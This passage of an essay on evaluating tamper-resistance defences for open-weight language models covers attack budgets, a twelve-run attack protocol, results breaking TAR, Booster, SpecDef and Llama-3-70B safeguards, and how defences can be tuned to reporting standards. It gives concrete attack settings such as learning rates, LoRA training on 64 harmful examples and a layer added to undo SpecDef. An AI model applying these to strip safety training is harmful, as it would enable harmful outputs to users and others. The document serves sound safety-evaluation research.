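More measurements can take a lot of compute when the model has to write full answers. Zloczower and colleagues ran 96 attacks, including some on extra undefended models, for a total of 324,000 steps of eight examples each, or about 2.6 million training examples. They also tested 2,016 checkpoints on 1,000 harmful requests each, which required about two million answers of up to 512 tokens. Multiple-choice tests take much less compute because the experimenter can read the model's choice from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters.

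The share of runs needed for the undefended reference depends on how many defences are compared with it. Zloczower and colleagues compared six defences with each reference, so the reference took only 12 of the 84 runs in their main experiment. A paper that tests a single defence with the same number of runs on each model uses half its runs on the reference.

A laboratory that can afford only a dozen runs could divide them like this:

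1. Attack the undefended model once at each of three widely spaced learning rates, and note the rate that reaches the target fastest without divergence.
2. Attack the defended model at that rate. If the run diverges, lower the rate for the next one. If the score barely moves, raise it. Stop after a success or after five runs.
3. If an attack succeeds, test the resulting model again on new questions. Then repeat the best setting on each model with two new seeds, so that each has three runs at its best setting.
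4. If all five attacks fail, repeat the one that came closest with four new seeds, so that it has five runs in all.

For TAR, the second stage would have ended after one run of 40 to 90 steps, because the undefended model's fastest learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, also broke TAR in every run. The dozen runs are much less convincing when the defence seems to hold. Five failures at one setting are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, and a search over four or five learning rates leaves most possible attacks untried.

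This version leaves out defence seeds, wide searches and all but one kind of attack. It should keep every item in the first row of the cost table, because those items only need to be written down. The paper should also state the number of runs in the same sentence as its main result.

Hossain and colleagues also had to reduce their search when they moved from small models to large ones. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they ran a 30-trial search with one attack, LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, instead of 40-trial searches with eight training attacks. The attack reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 on the 8-billion-weight version. They call these results preliminary, but the smaller search is enough to show that an attacker can break the larger model's safeguards. A low score from the same search would have been weak evidence that the model was safe.

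### Defences tuned to the standard

Developers can tune their defences to pass a standard test. If the weakened attack of Hossain and colleagues had been the standard, the tuned version of Booster would have looked like a nearly complete solution on Qwen3-8B, although it fails against the full attack.

Researchers can also complete a checklist without giving the information it asks for. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, has an appendix that answers Carlini and colleagues' checklist point by point. The entry on accuracy without an attack reads "We reported." Where the checklist asks for a precise threat model, the appendix mostly lists techniques that the defence does not use and does not state the attacker's goals or limits. The appendix is still useful because it names a good range of attacks, but a reader could easily mistake a full set of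 answers for a sound test.

Carlini and colleagues begin their list with a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They add that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one.

A standard can fix what researchers report without restricting how they attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) evaluates thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers studied the paper and its code, formed hypotheses about where the defence might fail, and built an attack around them, often over several rounds. The attacks differed, but every evaluation has the same parts: how the defence works, why the researchers chose it, their first hypotheses and experiments, and the final result.

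The SpecDef results show why a reporting standard has to leave the choice of attack open. With one layer modified at α = 100,000, Rosati and colleagues' ordinary relearning attack made the model collapse at step 10, with an accuracy of 16%. After they added one layer to undo part of the defence, the same training reached 62% in 130 steps, compared with 80 steps for a model without SpecDef. SpecDef would pass under a standard that allowed only the first attack, whereas both results would appear in the same units under a standard that fixed only the reported items.

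This reply doesn't remove the incentive completely, because developers can also tune a defence to the reported numbers. If every paper stopped at 510 steps, a defence that lasted 600 would look unbreakable. If every paper counted a doubling of WikiText2 perplexity as divergence, a developer could train a model to get worse at predicting Wikipedia text under attack while staying useful for other tasks. A standard should therefore require authors to state their step cap and divergence rule without prescribing the values.

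If every paper uses its own values and its own attack, readers can't compare the results. It would help if each paper reported full curves for one simple shared attack as well as its own strongest one, so that readers could apply a common target. Readers could use the shared attack to rank defences roughly, but only the strongest attack should count as evidence of security. Even that evidence depends on the skill and patience of the people who designed the attack, so the paper should describe how long they worked on it and what they tried.
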